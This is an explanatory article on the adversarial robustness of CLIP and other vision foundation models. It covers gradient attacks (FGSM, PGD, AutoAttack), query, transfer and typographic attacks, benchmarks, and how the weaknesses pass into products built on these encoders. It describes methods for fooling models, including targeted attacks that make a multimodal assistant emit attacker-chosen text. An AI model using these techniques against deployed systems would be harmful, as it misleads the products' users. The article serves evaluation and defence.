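# Zero-shot adversarial robustness of foundation models and the risk to products built on them

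## Pretrained models, adversarial inputs and zero-shot use

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and many others reuse, often for tasks nobody anticipated during training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported this effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that barely visible changes to a photograph could make a good classifier mislabel it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures.

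"Zero-shot" use means applying a model to a task without giving it training examples of that task. Zero-shot adversarial robustness is the share of right answers the model still gives under attack, on tasks for which nobody trained or hardened it. Many products can use the same pretrained model, so a weakness in it may appear in all of them. Much of the research concerns images, and within that, the CLIP family of models.

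### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training arranges the arrows so that those for inputs with similar content point in similar directions. The usual measure of this similarity is cosine similarity, which multiplies two embeddings coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

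CLIP, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Its training data were 400 million images with their captions. At each step the training program takes a batch of N image and caption pairs, embeds all of them, and computes the N × N table of cosine similarities. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and everything else is a mismatch. For image i the loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

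−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ (the "temperature") sets how heavily near misses count. The program computes the same loss in the other direction, from each caption to all the images, and averages the two. Lowering it pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The captions do the work that hand-made labels do elsewhere.

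Building a classifier then takes almost no extra work. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule. Each of the K classes gets a sentence t_k, "A photo of a (class k)". The classifier assigns image x to the class k with the highest cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)), where φ is the image encoder and ψ is the text encoder. Changing the class names turns a classifier for vehicles into one for birds. OpenAI also combined 80 wordings of the sentence ("a photo of a large ...", "a photo of a little ...") to make the result more stable.

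A toy example has three classes with invented text embeddings of two numbers each: cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and truck (0, −1). The picture has two grey pixels, with brightness 109 and 102 on a scale from 0 to 255. The encoder subtracts 100 from each brightness and divides the result by 10, so the picture's embedding is (0.9, 0.2), which has length 0.92. Its cosine similarity is 0.98 with cat, 0.22 with dog and −0.22 with truck, so the predicted class is "cat".

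The three text embeddings do not depend on the picture, so someone who can steer the picture's embedding can steer the answer, whatever classes the product uses.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Schlarmann and colleagues' definition has three conditions. Given an image x with true label y, an altered image z is adversarial if

- the classifier's top class for z is something other than y,
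- ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, and
- z is still a valid image, with every pixel inside the permitted range.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The two common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ℓ2, the square root of the summed squared changes. An ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a few pixels a lot if the rest are unchanged. The standard tests of CLIP mostly use ℓ∞.

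Image files commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, and this is why budgets come as fractions of 255. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out, such a file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range. For a mid-grey pixel of brightness 128 the common budgets come to this:

| Budget ε | Brightness the attacker may choose | Largest change, share of full range |
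|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 127 to 129 | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | 124 to 132 | 1.6% |
| 8/255 | 120 to 136 | 3.1% |

The attacker may change the red, green and blue values of every pixel at once, each by up to the allowed amount. Schlarmann and colleagues call targeted attacks at 4/255 imperceptible.

The budget is a convention for comparing models, and real attackers need not keep to it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes attackers who evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking and blurring images, without any optimisation.

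### How an attack finds one

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in one move, the fast gradient sign method: compute the gradient, meaning the direction in which each pixel would have to change for the loss to grow, and shift every pixel by the full ε in that direction. One big step works only if the loss keeps growing in the same direction all the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and looks again after each:

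z_next = clip( z + α · sign(gradient of the loss at z), x − ε, x + ε )

Here α is the step size, and "clip" pushes any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge.

When we run this on the toy picture with ε = 4/255 and a step of three brightness levels, the first pixel can range from 105 to 113 and the second from 98 to 106. The true label is cat, and the loss increases as the first pixel gets darker and the second gets brighter.

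| Stage | Pixels | Embedding | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 109, 102 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| After step 1 | 106, 105 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| After step 2 | 105, 106 | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.77 | −0.77 |

Step 1 weakens the "cat" prediction but doesn't change it. Step 2 would move the pixels to 103 and 108, which are out of bounds, so they are clipped to 105 and 106. The prediction is now "dog". More steps would be clipped to the same values. With a budget of 3/255, the attack would have failed because it could have got no further than (0.6, 0.5).

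The toy encoder is very sensitive, since a change of four grey levels in two pixels flips its answer. Much of the sensitivity of real encoders comes from the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a weighted sum of n inputs, where the weights have average size m. If an attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn. This change grows with n, while the change to each pixel stays at ε.

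A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 4/255, the change aligned with the weights moves the weighted sum by about 24. Random noise of the same strength typically moves it by about 0.06, because its effects mostly cancel. This is why a model can classify a noisy image correctly and still fail on an adversarial change that is no larger than the noise. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them locally for the same reasoning to apply, and the success of their one-step attack supports this.

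When PGD fails to find an adversarial input, one may still exist. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from small pictures of digits and objects, and they acknowledged that isolated worse cases might exist. Robust accuracy (the share of right answers on attacked inputs) is therefore always accuracy under a particular attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

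### What the attacker knows and wants

PGD needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the weights. NIST notes that this is a very strong assumption and that testers make it mainly to learn the worst case. An attacker without the weights has two main options.

One method is to query the target. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can send slightly different versions of a picture and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary between labels. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

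The other option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate, a similar model that is open to inspection, and sends the resulting input to the target. This may need no queries to the target beforehand. Its success depends on how vulnerable the target is and on the choice of surrogate.

A model's measured robustness depends heavily on how much access the attacker has to it. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attacked one CLIP model at 8/255 on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The model's accuracy was 0% under a white-box method closely related to PGD, about 43% under a query attack and about 65% under the same white-box method transferred from another model. It scores about 67% on unaltered ImageNet pictures, so a tester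 who tried only the transfer attack would have concluded that adversarial inputs barely affect it.

Products built on public encoders do not fit neatly into this scheme, because the attacker has white-box access to the encoder but may know nothing about the rest of the product.

An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the model must give a particular answer the attacker has picked. Targeted attacks generally need larger changes to the input. In the toy example, a change of 4/255 is enough to make the model answer "dog" instead of "cat". To get "truck", the attacker must darken both pixels, and "truck" scores higher than "cat" only when the change reaches 6/255. For a product that writes text, the target can be a whole sentence, such as an invitation to visit a fraudulent web address.

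### Natural changes are a different test

CLIP's early reputation for robustness was justified for changes in how objects are shown. A classifier trained on ImageNet usually does much worse on sketches, cartoons or odd camera angles of the same objects. OpenAI's researchers reported that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of this gap. In Wang and colleagues' figures, a ResNet-50 (a common image network) trained on ImageNet scored 76% on ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, while the CLIP model with the same architecture scored 60% and 61%. Wang and colleagues also found that overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets could account for part of this advantage.

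CLIP's robustness to sketches and odd angles does not extend to adversarial attacks. Such images are not chosen to defeat a particular model, whereas an attacker searches all the perturbations within the budget for one that makes that model fail. A model can therefore score high on natural variation and zero under attack, as CLIP does.

Hardening a model against pixel attacks can even lower its accuracy on naturally difficult images. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on images that are difficult without pixel-level tampering. The hardened CLIP models scored 34% on ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong, and 32% on photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them. Plain CLIP did better on both sets. SigLIP2, a newer Google encoder with no adversarial hardening, did best overall.

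Robustness can also mean stability under routine processing. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how far JPEG compression moves an image's embedding, a test that needs neither an attacker nor labels. A vendor who calls a model "robust" could mean any of these kinds of robustness, so a buyer has to ask which.

### Three ways of reusing an encoder

The simplest product uses the encoder zero-shot, as in the toy example. Its maker supplies class names and trains nothing. If the encoder's weights are public, an attacker can rebuild the whole classifier by guessing the class names.

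More often the maker freezes the encoder's weights and trains a new part, called a head, on top. *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses this arrangement, with DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta that learned without captions, feeding separate heads that classify pictures, outline objects and estimate depth. Many multimodal assistants (language models that also take images) are built the same way, with a language model in place of the head. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open assistants, both use CLIP's image encoder unchanged.

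Zero-shot classification uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, but Schlarmann and colleagues note that assistants use the raw embedding, including its length. A change that does not affect zero-shot classification can therefore still disrupt an assistant's output. Some heads for outlining objects also use the encoder's intermediate layers, which a test of the final embedding does not cover.

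The remaining way to use a pretrained encoder is fine-tuning, in which the product's maker continues training the encoder on the product's own data. This changes the weights, so an attacker who has only the public version must use it as a surrogate for the product's encoder. How well the surrogate works depends on how much the weights have changed, which outsiders rarely know.

### Three questions that people run together

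Tests of a pretrained model's adversarial robustness cover only the encoder, usually in zero-shot use and under white-box attack. Standard CLIP is extremely vulnerable in these tests.

A product built on the model needs its own robustness test, because an attack that moves the embedding may not change the product's output. In the toy example, the attack moved the picture's embedding from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.6). The output of a head that subtracts the second number from the first would fall from 0.7 to −0.1, while a head that adds them would output 1.1 both times. Real heads lie somewhere between these, and an attacker who knows the head can target the parts of the embedding it uses. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tests two complete assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, by running untargeted PGD on the image input and scoring their answers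 to questions about pictures. The two lost accuracy in different ways as the attack budget grew. They also differ in how they connect images to language and in how much training they had, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) drew attention to the question of whether robustness trained on one task holds on another. Mao and colleagues trained CLIP on adversarial examples from a small dataset and then attacked it on others. Accuracy under attack rose by more than 31 points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets, so a good deal of the protection transferred.

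Schlarmann and colleagues found that CLIP lost much of its ordinary accuracy outside ImageNet when trained with the method. Their explanation is that the training compares images only with the text embeddings of ImageNet's own classes, so nothing stops the encoder from distorting the embedding space around all other words. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also reports that encoders hardened this way do fine on ImageNet but lose significant accuracy elsewhere, and attributes the loss to the narrow range of training images.

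Researchers now usually attack a hardened model both on the dataset used to harden it and on datasets that were not. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), for instance, hardens CLIP on ImageNet, then attacks it with 20 steps of PGD at 1/255 on ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The problem remains open, and new methods are still appearing. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) proposes limiting, for each image, how far hardening can move an embedding from its position in the original CLIP.

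## Measuring the robustness of a pretrained model

A robust accuracy figure means little without the settings used to measure it. The tester must choose an attacker and a budget, then the datasets and class names, the attacks and their number of steps, and finally the number of images. The test produces a clean and a robust accuracy for each dataset.

### Choosing the settings

The weights of CLIP and many other encoders that products reuse are public, so it is natural to assume a white-box attacker. A perturbation budget of 4/255 is standard for ImageNet images, but published tests range from 1/255 to 8/255. Testing several budgets is useful because a model that scores 0% under a large budget may still show some resistance under a small one. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* attacked an unmodified CLIP at 1/255 with 20 steps of PGD. Average accuracy over 15 datasets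 fell from 64.9% to 7.2%. Accuracy under attack was 38.5% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, and 0% on a dataset of aircraft types.

Schlarmann and colleagues use ImageNet and 13 other datasets, which range from cars and flowers to satellite images and tissue slides. The wording of the sentences that contain the class names matters little. Wang and colleagues had a program search for better wordings, and the phrases it found, such as "lovely picture show the", raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's ResNet50 by about two points but barely changed its accuracy under attack.

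The class names themselves matter more. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* reports that encoders hardened on ImageNet's narrow classes did poorly under attack when the classes were broader, such as "equine" in place of "horse" and "zebra". If the product has a class list, the test should use it.

Attacks are slow, so most tests use a random sample of images. With n images and a robust accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For p near one half, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 4 with 500. If the model misclassifies all 1,000 attacked images, its true robust accuracy is probably below 0.3%.

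*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) includes a run on the full test sets of 16 datasets, with PGD cut to 10 steps to keep the computation manageable. For a safety assessment, a stronger attack on a smaller sample is usually better. A small sample produces an error of known size that can go in either direction, while a weak attack always overstates robustness, by an unknown amount. Computing time rarely justifies a weaker attack. Wang and colleagues ran eleven attacks in about 45 minutes on average, using four consumer graphics cards of a 2016 design.

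Results should be listed per dataset because an average can hide a broken model. PCAM, a dataset of tissue-slide images, has only two classes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, and no attack can lower that. In Schlarmann and colleagues' results, one hardened CLIP model scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack at both 2/255 and 4/255, which is what constant guessing would produce. PCAM alone contributes almost 4 of the 32.4 points in that model's average at 4/255.

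A scoring mistake can push robust accuracy above clean accuracy. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) traces this to attacks on images that the model already misclassifies, and finds it in tests of defences that correct the embedding. This probably happens because an untargeted attack uses the true label to choose the direction in which it shifts the embedding, so a defence that detects and reverses the shift can produce the correct label by accident. Tests can avoid this by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and leaving the rest unaltered. Two published defences had inflated scores because their tests did not do this.

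### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

PGD takes steps of a fixed size, so it may overshoot or creep, and it follows the gradient of a single loss, so it stalls if that gradient vanishes. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard set of attacks that needs no hand-tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD, a version of PGD that cuts its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. It uses cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class.
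- APGD again with another loss, called DLR, aimed at the likeliest wrong classes one at a time.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It alters random squares of the picture and keeps the alterations that help.

The extra loss is included partly because of rounding. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.14. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the classifier's answer for any picture, but it reduces the cross-entropy to about 0.000000002. A computer using 32-bit arithmetic can round both that value and its gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in.

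In its basic form, DLR (difference of logits ratio) takes the right class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes, divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates the result. Here it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by ten gives the same value, −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10) = −0.5.

Gradient masking occurs when an attack cannot find a useful gradient, so the model looks robust even though adversarial inputs exist. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this failure in networks that read marks on voting ballots. The networks were so confident that some gradients came out as exactly zero, and a modified DLR loss solved the problem.

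Unmodified CLIP is also vulnerable to attackers who don't have its gradients. *CLIPure* (2025) ran Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, at 8/255 on samples of 512 images and found an average accuracy of 3.6% over 13 datasets.

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers measured accuracy more for some models than for others. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* compares several hardened CLIP encoders at 1/255. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was about 1 to 2 points lower than under 20-step PGD for a smaller encoder (ViT-B), and about 2 to 5 points lower for a larger one (ViT-L). At 4/255, two of the hardening methods swap ranks when AutoAttack replaces PGD, though less than half a point separates them under either attack.

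### A test that made CLIP look robust

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, used CLIP to check whether an altered picture still shows what its label says. This check would be unreliable if an attack could fool CLIP, so they compared CLIP with XCiT-L12, a classifier trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks, and concluded that CLIP was more robust.

They call their attack FGSM, which is the name of the one-step method, but the figures follow it through 80 steps. These are the probabilities that each model gave to the true class and to the class the attacker wanted:

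| Step | CLIP, true class | CLIP, attacker's class | XCiT, true class | XCiT, attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

Both models come to favour the attacker's class, the hardened one by step 40 and CLIP by step 80. The comparison has no stated perturbation budget, so we can't tell from the figures how much the images had changed by then. The ε of 0.003 (a little under 1/255) belongs to a different experiment. CLIP also gave the attacker's class a much lower probability at the start, so the attack had to raise it further.

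Schlarmann and colleagues measured how often a model still answers correctly when attacked within a stated perturbation budget. They ran the first two attacks of AutoAttack, with 100 steps each, on ViT-L/14, the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Its average accuracy on the 13 zero-shot datasets fell from 73.1% on clean images to 0.0% at a budget of 2/255. Its highest accuracy on any dataset at that budget was 0.1%, on sketches, while hardened versions of the encoder averaged 42% to 46%. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) used the same attacks and budgets on 1,000 images per dataset and also found no robustness in the original CLIP.

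The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast a probability falls with no stated limit on the change, and a slow fall under a weak attack doesn't show that the model can withstand a strong one. Schlarmann and colleagues' figure is the right one for judging a product.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that gradient masking could protect CLIP in production. This is poor advice for a public model, since an attacker can download the weights and compute the gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* lists gradient masking, badly configured attacks and too narrow a choice of attacks among the common reasons for overestimating a defence.

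Wang and colleagues tested their largest CLIP model on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. It kept 62.8% accuracy under FGSM, a true one-step attack, at 8/255, but 0% under BIM, which takes 12 smaller steps within the same budget.

Some failed attacks can be detected from the results. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so if accuracy rises with the budget, the attack is at fault. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such erratic behaviour for one of its networks. An attacker with gradients should also do at least as well as one without. On CIFAR-10, one of Wang and colleagues' comparison models, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, scored 91.1% under BIM, a white-box attack, but 83.9% under a gradient-free query attack. It scored 0% at the same budget under DeepFool, another white-box method, so the 91.1% almost certainly reflects a failed attack. Wang and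 colleagues average accuracy over attacks, so a failed attack raises the model's score. AutoAttack avoids this by keeping the worst result for each image.

### The RoZ benchmark

Wang and colleagues built RoZ (short for Robustness on Zero-shot) to check CLIP's reputation for robustness across many kinds of test. They compared six CLIP models with ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. Four of the CLIP models have a counterpart with the same architecture: ResNet50, ResNet101, and the vision transformers ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which cut a picture into squares 32 or 16 pixels wide. The tests fall into these groups:

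- Seven natural shifts, made of unaltered pictures such as sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and objects in unusual positions.
- Three synthetic shifts. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, ImageNet-P applies small changes such as a slight rotation in sequence, and Stylized ImageNet replaces the textures of objects.
- Eleven attacks, of which four are white-box, four are transfer attacks, two use queries, and one, the typographic attack, writes words on the picture.

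The pixel attacks used a perturbation limit of 8/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is more robust than the standard models to natural shifts but less robust to nearly everything else. Its accuracy on the synthetic shifts and attacks was 11.8 points lower on average.

That average proves less than it seems to. CLIP's clean ImageNet accuracy is already 14 to 17 points below that of its counterparts, so a shortfall of 11.8 points under stress could come entirely from the lower starting point. A fairer comparison looks at how much each model loses. The table averages the four transfer attacks and the two query attacks on ImageNet, rounded to whole percentages:

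| Model | Clean | Transfer attacks | Points lost | Query attacks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 76 | 52 | 24 | 59 | 17 |
| ResNet50, CLIP | 60 | 53 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| ResNet101, standard | 76 | 49 | 28 | 59 | 18 |
| ResNet101, CLIP | 62 | 55 | 7 | 36 | 26 |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 79 | 77 | 2 | 72 | 7 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63 | 62 | 2 | 41 | 23 |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84 | 79 | 5 | 76 | 9 |
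| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 67 | 63 | 4 | 43 | 24 |

The clean figures come from the full validation set and the others from 1,000 images, so differences of about 3 points could be chance.

Under transfer attacks, CLIP's ResNets lose far less accuracy than the standard ones, the opposite of what the averages suggest. This isn't good evidence for CLIP either, because the test mostly measures how much a model resembles the surrogate, the model used to prepare the attacks. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which resembles the standard ResNets in both architecture and training data. The standard transformers resemble it less and lost hardly any accuracy. Someone attacking a product built on CLIP would choose a CLIP surrogate.

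The query attacks need no surrogate, and CLIP still loses more in every pair, so the conclusion holds. The scores themselves are less reliable because the attacks seem to have been weak. They ran for only 12 steps, and CLIP scored much lower under Square Attack at the same budget, although on other datasets. A stronger query attack might also lower the standard models' scores.

White-box attacks leave little to compare. BIM took every CLIP model to 0% on ImageNet and left the best standard model with 2.1%.

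Results on the synthetic shifts are mixed. On ImageNet-C, the standard ResNet50 lost 37 points and CLIP's lost 33, while the standard ViT-B/16 lost 24 and CLIP's lost 25, so most of the accuracy gap between the standard and CLIP models on this benchmark was present before any corruption. ImageNet-P measures how often the predicted class changes across a sequence of slightly altered images, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. CLIP's predictions changed about twice as often as the standard model's in all four pairs, and clean accuracy does not explain this difference as simply.

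### What each metric hides

Wang and colleagues score models with two measures from earlier work on natural shifts. Effective robustness is

acc₂(m) − β(acc₁(m))

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the harder one, and β the accuracy on the harder set that one would expect from ordinary ImageNet models with the same acc₁. If ordinary models with 60% on ImageNet usually get 25% on sketches, then a model with 60% and 35% has an effective robustness of +10 points. This allows for different starting points but hides how good the model is in absolute terms. It is also of little use under strong attacks, where ordinary models score about zero whatever their clean accuracy. A model that fails completely then does just as well as expected.

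Relative robustness is acc₂(m′) − acc₂(m), where m′ is a version of model m intended to be more robust. It suits before-and-after comparisons and ignores clean accuracy. CLIP is not a modified ImageNet classifier, so comparing the two this way mixes robustness with their other differences. For ResNet50 on ImageNet-C, relative robustness is −12.5 points, a smaller gap than the 16 points on clean images. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP and the standard models have comparable effective robustness outside the natural shifts, but that CLIP has worse relative robustness. Their verdict against CLIP therefore relies heavily on relative robustness.

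Another way to allow for the starting point is to divide accuracy under stress by clean accuracy, which gives the share of performance kept. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu et al., 2022) uses the complement, the share lost, which is (s_c − s_p)/s_c, where s_c is the clean score and s_p the score on altered inputs. On a task of matching pictures with captions, with 17 kinds of image corruption and style change, zero-shot CLIP lost a smaller share than the four other models tested. This doesn't contradict RoZ, because the test used corruptions rather than attacks and compared CLIP with other image-text models. The measure can make a bad model look robust, since a model that always gives the same answer keeps 100% of its accuracy.

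Accuracy at a fixed budget can't distinguish between models that all score zero, so RoZ also reports the median, over all images, of the smallest change the attack finds that fools the model. Under DeepFool, this median is 0.0020 of the brightness range for the standard ResNet50 and 0.0002 for CLIP's, or about half a brightness level and a twentieth of one. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole levels, so it can't hold either change. CLIP looks ten times as fragile by this measure, but in practice both models fail at the smallest change a file can hold.

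Part of that factor of ten may come from images that the models get wrong even without an attack. If those images count as needing no change, 40% of CLIP's values are zero before the attack starts, compared with 24% for the standard model. The overall median then falls on an image that is more fragile than 84% of the images CLIP gets right, compared with 66% for the standard model. The median also depends on the attack, because a better attack would find smaller changes.

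Another way to compare models with different clean accuracy is to attack only the images that all of them classify correctly, so that every model starts at 100%. But these are the easy images, and adding one poor model changes the test for all the others. None of these measures can replace clean and robust accuracy, from which a reader can work out most of the rest.

### Words written on the picture

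The typographic attack needs no weights, gradients or queries, and it has no pixel budget. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Wang and colleagues picked a wrong class at random and printed its name at eight fixed places on the image. The attack succeeds if the model then predicts the printed class.

Printing the name of a wrong class on the images made CLIP's ResNet50 predict that class for 40% of them, compared with 0.03% for the standard ResNet50. The standard model lost about 7 points of accuracy because the words cover parts of the picture. Its 0.03% is the rate expected by chance if its wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, so the meaning of the words did not affect its predictions.

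The CIFAR-10 results show why the attack success rate matters. It was 8% for the standard ResNet50, again about what chance would give with ten classes, and 99% for CLIP's ResNet50. Accuracy alone would make the two models look almost equally vulnerable, falling to 14% for the standard model and 0.2% for CLIP's, because the pictures are so small that even four printed words hide most of the object.

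CLIP has this weakness because its training rewards the image encoder for matching pictures with text, and a picture of a word is a good match for that word. In RoZ the attack worked on 13% of ImageNet pictures with ViT-B/32 and on 25% with ViT-B/16. *SCAM* (2025), a benchmark of photographs with misleading words in the scene, found the same pattern. Vision transformers resist better than ResNets, but they become more vulnerable as the squares get smaller, perhaps because small squares preserve the shapes of letters. Model size made no noticeable difference.

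*SCAM* tested 99 models, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots. The words lowered accuracy by 26 points on average across these models, and words added by computer had about the same effect as real ones. A tester can therefore add words to existing test images, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of taking new photographs.

Later work found that identifiable parts of the network give it the ability to read text in images. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates these parts and suppresses them while the model runs. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports that several multimodal assistants give better answers when a picture contains misleading words. Neither method retrains the encoder, but both would presumably be a bad fit for a product that has to read signs or labels.

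### Had CLIP seen the test images before?

CLIP's good results on natural shifts may be partly due to similar pictures in its training data. OpenAI had checked for such overlap, but Wang and colleagues object that its check assumes that overlapping images are distributed like the rest of the test set. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so they ran their own check on YFCC100M, a public collection that forms part of it. They embedded the YFCC100M and test pictures with one of CLIP's encoders, removed every test picture whose cosine similarity to a training picture exceeded a threshold, and scored CLIP again on the rest.

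Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected the same way as ImageNet, and rose on Stylized ImageNet. Wang and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that overlap helped. They also used Google's image search and found identical or very similar copies of some ImageNetV2 pictures.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. YFCC100M covers only a small part of the training data, so the real overlap may be larger. But two pictures with highly similar embeddings aren't necessarily duplicates. They may only be clear, typical views of a common object, and removing such pictures makes any test harder. Scoring the ImageNet-trained models on the same reduced sets would help distinguish these explanations. If they lost as much accuracy as CLIP, the removed pictures were just easy ones. ImageNetV2 is also the natural shift on which CLIP has no advantage over the standard models in plain accuracy,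 so a fall there is weak evidence about the sketches and renditions on which it does best.

Overlap has little bearing on the attack results. CLIP scores zero under white-box attack whether or not it had seen the pictures before.

### Newer encoders

CLIP dates from 2021, and many newer products use other encoders. The evidence on these mostly concerns natural variation and routine damage. In *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's successor to DINOv2 had the best result on ImageNet-C among the models compared, using a simple classifier trained on its output. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* covers four CLIP encoders and the DINOv2 family, but only under routine processing. Google's SigLIP family has been tested with misleading words. In *SCAM*, the original SigLIP held up better than a CLIP transformer trained on the same data. Jia and colleagues extended such tests of SigLIP2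 from classification to outlining objects and answering questions.

No white-box pixel test of unmodified SigLIP2 or DINOv3 appears to have been published. Good scores on corruptions and natural shifts don't establish robustness to an attacker who alters pixels, as CLIP's failure under attack shows. Both encoders have public weights, so a team that plans to build on one can run the two APGD attacks on 1,000 images itself. Until then, it should assume a result close to CLIP's.

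## Testing whether downstream models inherit the weakness

An attack on a public encoder matters to a product only if it changes the product's answers. For a frozen encoder with a linear head, a short calculation gives how far the embedding must move before an answer can change.

### How far an embedding can safely move

A linear head stores a list of weights w_k for each class k. It computes the class's score, w_k · e, by multiplying the weights and the embedding e coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The head predicts the class y with the highest score, which exceeds the score of another class j by (w_y − w_j) · e.

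An attack that moves the embedding from e to e + d changes this lead by (w_y − w_j) · d. The worst case for y is a movement directly against w_y − w_j, which lowers the lead by the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So y still beats j if

(w_y − w_j) · e > ‖w_y − w_j‖ × ‖d‖

and the prediction survives if this holds for every rival. In words, the lead has to exceed the length of the weight difference times the length of the movement. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes no difference, because both sides grow tenfold.

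In the toy example from the first section, the attack moved the picture's embedding from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.6), a distance of 0.57. Suppose three products use this encoder, each with two classes, and a and b stand for the embedding's two numbers:

| Lead of the first class | Before the attack | Safe distance | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.1 |
| a + b | 1.1 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
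| a + b − 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

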